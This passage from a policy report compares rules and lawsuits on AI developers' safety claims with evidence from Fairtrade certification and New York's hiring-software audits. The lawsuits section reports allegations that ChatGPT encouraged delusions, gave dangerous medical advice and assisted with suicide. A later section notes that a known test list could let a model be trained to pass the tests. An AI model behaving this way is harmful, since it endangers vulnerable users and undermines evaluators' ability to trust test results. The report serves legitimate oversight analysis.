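California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, deals with this most directly. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars developers with annual revenue above $500 million from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

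Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This seems fair, since nobody can be certain about catastrophic risk. It also means a company is unlikely to get in trouble for wrongly calling a risk "low". It would be more likely to get in trouble if it said it reviewed every model before release but its records showed it had skipped one.

SB 53 requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have made them hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

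The law also protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Larger developers have to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. FLOCERT's experience with allegations suggests that this could be one of the more useful parts of the law. But it covers a fairly narrow group of employees, and it probably wouldn't cover an outside reviewer who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

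New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and doesn't require an outside audit either. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

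The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, though Meta refused to in 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models.

A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, and no more dangerous than, one the company has already assessed. The second is when the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, which could happen quite often because few organisations can do the work.

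A signatory must include any available reports from these evaluators in the file it sends to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. It publishes only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary can leave out sensitive details.

| Rule | What the developer must disclose | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries, the role of any outside evaluators, serious incidents | None required |
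| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework, serious incidents | None required |
| EU code of practice | Framework and model reports to the AI Office, with some summaries for the public | Evaluation of the model, with two exceptions |

None of the three requires an audit, meaning that someone outside the company checks whether its safety claims are true. The EU code requires an evaluation, which would show what a model can do but not necessarily whether the company has the safeguards it describes. The FRONTIER Act would require audits, but it is still only a bill.

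### Lawsuits over what OpenAI said about ChatGPT

Governments can also sue after the public has relied on a claim. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the attorneys general also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

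OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. This may well be true, but OpenAI could still have told parents that its product was safer than it was, and the states will have to prove that it did.

These suits concern harm to individual users. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly address catastrophes, so most of what the states allege would fall outside those laws. A lawsuit has a great advantage over METR's reviews because a court can order a company to hand over documents, but this happens after people have been hurt.

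The ASA could settle the Sainsbury's complaint by looking at a web page and asking the company about its scheme. "ChatGPT is safe for children" is harder to judge. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so even a very rare failure would hurt many people. If users had a billion conversations a day and one in a million went badly wrong, there would be 1,000 such failures a day. A court would have to decide how rare such failures must be before a company can call the product safe.

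### Testing for the US government before release

The US government sees some models before the public does. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement.

In practice, the government has been able to keep models off the market. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is, in effect, a licensing system.

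By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of the tests would help a developer train a model to pass them, and the results might help someone build a weapon.

When a model comes out after government testing, people will tend to assume that it passed. Without knowing the terms of the testing, they can't tell what it passed, how bad a result would have stopped the release, or whether the testers had time to finish. Fairtrade keeps its audit reports private, but anyone can read its standards and FLOCERT's checklists. The government could at least publish the subjects it tests for and the access it receives without revealing any test questions.

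### A seal or a written opinion

A simple seal for AI models could be useful because most people will never read a risk report, and a business choosing between two models may want a quick answer. A seal would also give the developer a clear target, and the certifier could withdraw it, whereas METR can publish a critical review but has no certificate to suspend.

A seal doesn't show how far a model is below the failure limit. Suppose the limit for a safeguard is 3,000 failures per million attacks. A model that fails 2,900 times per million and one that fails 100 times would both get the seal. A developer with a model just under the limit would have little commercial reason to improve it.

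A seal also goes out of date. A Fairtrade producer's certificate is valid for four years, which may be reasonable for a cooperative that grows the same crop on the same land. AI developers release new models every few months, so a four-year seal certifying low risk would be worthless, and even a one-year seal would be risky.

A more basic objection to putting a seal on a claim about hidden misalignment is that there is no agreed pass mark, so the seal would make a disputed judgement look like a measurement.

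A written opinion avoids most of this. The reviewers can explain what they saw, which conclusions they accept and why, and what would change their minds. Other experts can also find mistakes in a published argument.

The weakness of an auditor's opinion is that few people will read it, so most will hear about it from the company or a headline. The ASA didn't think a link to an explanation was enough for people buying tea, and people downloading a chatbot are probably no more likely to read one. If the opinion has no fixed verdict, the company can also easily quote only the most favourable sentence.

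Financial auditors have a partial solution. They choose one of a few standard verdicts, including a clean opinion, a qualified opinion and a refusal to give an opinion, and explain the basis for their choice. A listed company has to publish the auditor's report with its accounts. Reviewers of AI developers could do the same, with "we could not see enough to judge" as one of the verdicts. A developer that mentioned an outside review in its publicity would have to give the verdict in the reviewer's words and link to the full review.

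Seals could still be useful for narrow claims that an auditor can test directly, such as "On 1 December, an outside auditor halted 50 randomly chosen training jobs, and all of them stopped within 35 seconds". That would fit on a web page, and a reader would know exactly what the auditor had checked, but it would be much less impressive as advertising than "independently certified as safe".

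## What certification and compulsory audits have changed

A label can be accurate and widely trusted without raising anyone's pay. Researchers have to compare certified producers with similar uncertified ones to find out whether certification has an effect. This is difficult because cooperatives choose whether to join. If members of certified cooperatives earn more, it may be because well-run cooperatives are more likely to apply.

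Several teams have tried anyway. They generally found that certification does something for farmers and little or nothing for the people farmers hire.

### Wages in Ethiopia and Uganda

The most critical study came from SOAS, a college of the University of London. *Fairtrade, Employment and Poverty Reduction in Ethiopia and Uganda* (Cramer, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) covered 12 areas that grew coffee, tea or flowers for export, four of which had a Fairtrade-certified producer. The British government paid about £690,000 for the work, and Fairtrade had no part in designing it.

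The researchers wanted to reach casual workers, whom official lists of households often leave out. They recorded every place where someone slept, including shacks and rented rooms, and drew their sample from those records. About 1,700 people answered a long questionnaire. In one area, security officials detained research assistants for several hours and lectured the senior researchers on what the officials considered proper methods, including asking the owner of a large export business to pick the workers for interview.

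Workers in the Fairtrade areas usually earned less. The table gives their average daily pay as a share of the average in areas without a certified producer:

| Crop and country | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, Ethiopia | 71% | 62% |
| Coffee, Uganda | 85% | 110% |
| Flowers, Ethiopia | 71% | 59% |
| Tea, Uganda | 71% | 67% |

They also got fewer days of work. Ethiopian coffee workers on daily or monthly pay averaged 42 days a year in a job with a certified employer and 61 days with an uncertified one. Men and women together earned 67 percent as much per day in the Fairtrade coffee area, so someone with both disadvantages would earn less than half as much from the job over a year:

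*0.67 × 42 ÷ 61 ≈ 46 percent*

Factors other than Fairtrade might explain some of these differences. Large farms tend to pay better than small ones, and some of the uncertified areas had large coffee or tea estates. Cramer and colleagues therefore compared workers of the same sex and similar age, education and job, at employers of similar size. Workers in the Fairtrade areas still earned less per day, by 20 to 28 percent in coffee and around 40 percent in Ugandan tea.

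The researchers returned to the coffee areas one or two years later. Among about 100 Ugandan workers they interviewed both times, inflation-adjusted pay had hardly changed in the Fairtrade area but had risen 27 to 30 percent elsewhere. In Ethiopia, inflation-adjusted pay had fallen everywhere, and by more in the Fairtrade area.

Cramer and colleagues concluded that Fairtrade had made no positive difference to wage workers in the places they studied, though they did not claim that it caused low wages.

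### Fairtrade's objections

Fairtrade International (2014) responded in May that it valued rigorous independent research, but it did not accept the study's findings. According to a press report reposted by Democracy for Ethiopia as *Fairtrade failing to deliver benefits* (2014), the organisation called the conclusions unfair and complained that the study had in places compared workers around small Fairtrade farms with workers on large plantations.

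In a press release quoted by the blogger jaanpill in *Does Fairtrade certification benefit poor farmers?*, the researchers replied that wages were still lower after they had allowed for farm size. This answer is good but limited. Pay differed between Fero and Kochere, the two Ethiopian areas of small coffee farms, even though neither had large estates.

But places can differ in more than farm size. Kochere, the uncertified area, had what its owner called the largest coffee washing station in Africa, and an international roaster had worked closely with the station for years. That could have raised wages in Kochere regardless of what Fairtrade did in Fero.

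One of the study's comparisons supports this suspicion. Within Fero, the certified cooperative's processing stations paid only about 5 percent less than private ones, which could be chance. Kochere's main private station paid over 30 percent more than the cooperative, so most of that gap was between the two places rather than between certified and uncertified employers in the same place. A similar check in Uganda, which covered only 54 jobs, gave the researchers more support because pay for work on other crops was about the same in the two areas of small farms.

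The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argued that the study could not show whether Fairtrade works. The study covered only one certified area for each crop in each country, and interviewing more people in those areas would not have changed that. It is fairly good evidence that Fairtrade brought these workers no large gain, but much weaker evidence that it harmed them.

According to Foodservice Footprint's *SOAS report claims Fairtrade fails the poorest workers in Ethiopia and Uganda*, Fairtrade also objected that the researchers had not measured how much of the crop was sold on Fairtrade terms, and that the only certified flower farm in the study had left the scheme in 2011. Simon Maxwell's *In Defence of Fair Trade* added that the study's question was narrow. Maxwell sat on the Fairtrade Foundation's board, but he had a point, because a scheme can help farmers without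 helping their workers.

### Cocoa in Côte d'Ivoire and coffee in Costa Rica

Meemken and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Fairtrade on the livelihoods of poor rural workers*, came closer to testing whether the certifier's view of a workplace matters. They surveyed 50 cocoa cooperatives in Côte d'Ivoire, half of them certified. Their sample included 500 member farmers, 250 labourers on those farmers' land, and 250 people who worked for the cooperatives themselves, for example in their warehouses.

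Farmers and the cooperatives' own employees were better off where the cooperative was certified, but the farm labourers who harvested the cooperatives' cocoa were not.

Meemken explained in a University of Göttingen press release that Fairtrade regularly checks conditions at the cooperative, but that checking pay on thousands of small farms is expensive and therefore rare. Still, she said, "it doesn't work without monitoring."

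This study covers 25 certified cooperatives instead of one per crop, so conditions peculiar to one place are much less likely to distort its results. It is still not an experiment, because the certified cooperatives had chosen to join.

*The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) uses records of every coffee mill in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014. Certified mills got higher prices, sold more and were less likely to close. The advantage in price and sales appeared when the world price was low enough for Fairtrade's minimum price to matter. This pattern is convincing because mills that were simply better run should also have done better when the world price was high.

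Some of the money reached coffee farm owners, whose incomes rose. Part of their gain came from intermediaries, who earned less. Dragusanu and colleagues found no effect on unskilled workers, the poorest group in the industry.

A systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that pools research on social policy, reached much the same conclusion about certification schemes in general. Certified farmers received higher prices and earned more from their crops, but certification did not seem to raise workers' wages, and it was unclear whether farming households had more money overall. The review's lead author, Carlos Oya, was also one of the SOAS researchers, so the review is not entirely independent of their work.

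LeBaron (2018), in *The Global Business of Forced Labour*, studied the worst abuses in Indian tea and Ghanaian cocoa. Her team surveyed more than 1,000 workers and interviewed over 120 in depth, according to *The endemic problem of forced labour*, published by SPERI, her research institute at Sheffield. Nearly a quarter of the cocoa workers had not been paid for some of their work, and 40 percent of the tea workers had faced unfair wage deductions.

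These figures cover everyone in the survey, so they don't by themselves show what certification changed. LeBaron's more informative finding was that 95 percent of the cocoa workers did not know whether their farm was certified. Few of them were therefore likely to complain to a certifier.

### Whether it matters what the certifier can see

The hypothesis that certification helps mainly where the certifier can observe what happens would explain many of these results, but some studies fit it better than others.

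| Group | Could the certifier easily check? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ivorian cooperatives' employees | Yes | Better off |
| Labourers on Ivorian cocoa farms | No | No effect |
| Costa Rican mills and farm owners | Yes, for the mill's selling price | Higher prices and incomes |
| Unskilled Costa Rican coffee workers | No | No effect |
| Pickers on small Ethiopian and Ugandan farms | No | No gain |
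| Staff of the Ethiopian cooperative's processing stations | Yes | No gain over private stations nearby |
| Workers on the certified Ethiopian flower farm | Yes | Lower pay and fewer benefits |

The last two rows count against the hypothesis. A flower farm has greenhouses, a payroll and staff who work most of the year, so an auditor can check it far more easily than a coffee harvest. Yet only 7 percent of workers on the certified farm had sick leave and 4 percent had paid medical care, compared with 62 and 53 percent on uncertified farms. This evidence is inconclusive because it comes from one certified farm, which soon left the scheme. But Cramer and colleagues also cite a 2013 report by Oxfam and a tea industry partnership, which found that certified tea estates paid no more than uncertified ones in the regions it covered.

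An auditor may also fail to look for problems. Staff at the Ugandan coffee cooperatives described an audit lasting a few days, with the auditor mostly at headquarters going through papers they had prepared. Visits to a few farms took only a day or two. The checklist at the time included little about wages on members' farms with fewer than 20 workers, so the auditor had little reason to ask about those wages.

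That points to a rival explanation, that Fairtrade's rules required too little of small farmers. Fairtrade gave much the same answer about the Peruvian pickers in 2007. In *Does Fairtrade benefit farmers and rural labourers in Africa?* (2019), Meemken and colleagues call for clearer labour standards for farm workers as well as better monitoring. More visits would achieve little without clearer standards.

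Low sales on Fairtrade terms could also explain the results. If a coffee cooperative sells a tenth of its crop as Fairtrade and receives the current premium of 20 cents a pound, the premium averages 2 cents a pound over the whole crop, or about $2.64 for a 60-kilogram sack. That could not raise wages much, even if the members spent all of it on wages.

Money may also partly explain the Ivorian result. Meemken and colleagues write in their summary that certification helped cooperatives offer their members more services, which created more and better-paid jobs. Cooperatives receive both the premium and the inspections, so their employees are much closer to both than farm labourers are. The study can't separate the effect of the premium from that of the inspections.

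Zonneveld's 2006 explanation, that the farmers themselves were poor, is less convincing. In Côte d'Ivoire and Costa Rica, the farmers gained but their workers still didn't. Not all cooperative members are poor, either. One prize-winning member of the Ethiopian cooperative hired about 50 people at peak season.

A more plausible explanation, which does not involve auditors, is that a farmer with more money does not need to raise wages if plenty of people will work for the usual rate. This would account for every result for farm labourers in the table.

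An experiment like the one on pollution auditors in Gujarat could distinguish between these explanations. Fairtrade would keep the price, premium and rules the same for a group of certified cooperatives and send auditors to check pickers' pay at harvest time in a random half of them. If pay rose only in that half, it would show that pay had been lower because auditors weren't checking it at harvest.

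The evidence so far suggests that being able to see a workplace helps but isn't enough, and that somebody also has to set a demanding rule and enforce it. Many of the Ethiopian flower workers who talked to the SOAS researchers said the biggest improvement in their working lives had been paid maternity leave, which the government had introduced and enforced.

### New York's compulsory audits of hiring software

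New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023, so it is possible to count how many companies have complied. Local Law 144 covers software that helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The employer must have the tool independently audited for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

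Auditors report an "impact ratio" for each group:

*impact ratio = share of the group selected ÷ share of the most-selected group*

If a tool passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

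In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits in the autumn of 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 (5 percent) had posted an audit, 13 (3 percent) had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both.

The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used such software. Others may have sent notices by email, or posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. Most importantly, the employer decides whether the law applies to it. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how their managers used the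 score.

Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers published were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking.

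Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools turn out to be biased. All 50 employers with good results publish them, but only two of the others do. A reader would find 52 audits, 96 percent of them good, and would wrongly conclude that biased tools were rare, even if every published audit was accurate.

The city also found few violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). He called the enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Among 32 companies, his staff found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

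The comptroller's staff evidently looked harder than the department did, but even they found only "potential" violations. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit. An enforcer would most want to find these employers. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

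None of this shows whether hiring became fairer. Wright and colleagues thought it impossible to tell from the published audits whether the law was reducing or increasing discrimination. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), so an employer there can't comply just by publishing a bad score.

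### How far New York's experience applies to frontier developers

Frontier developers would find it harder to hide from an audit law than New York employers do. New York has thousands of employers, and nobody has a list of those that use hiring software. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so it would be obvious if one of them published no audit. The FRONTIER Act uses developers' spending and revenue to decide who needs an audit, and these are much easier to establish than how much weight a manager gives a hiring score.

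The same uncertainty could still apply to models that a developer uses only internally, because outsiders don't know how many there are. If there is no report on an internal model, the model may not exist, the developer may have decided that the rule doesn't cover it, or the developer may have skipped the assessment. The EU code's exception for models similar to earlier ones leaves the same kind of gap. A rule could close much of this gap by requiring developers to give the regulator a list of all their large models and explain why they consider any of them exempt.

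New York also put the duty on the wrong company, the employer. Most employers rent their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's system or training data. A law on frontier developers would apply to the company that has the model. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Reviewers of frontier models face the same questions with much less guidance, since New York's rules at least give a formula for the impact ratio.

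The unpublished audits are probably the most useful warning. An AI developer that could commission several reviews and choose which to release would have the same reason to keep the bad ones private as a New York employer does. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would stop a developer from hiding a bad result from the government, but not necessarily from the public.

New York's law can't show whether audits would make frontier models safer. The catastrophes that frontier audits are meant to prevent have not happened, so nobody could measure a fall in their number, whereas researchers could count the thousands of decisions that hiring software makes. Researchers could still measure narrower things, such as how often attacks get past a safeguard or how long a training job takes to stop. A dozen companies are too few for a randomised trial that compares whole companies, but an auditor could choose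 at random which safeguards to examine at each company and later test all of them. Somebody would have to take the first measurements before the audits began so that any improvement could be measured.
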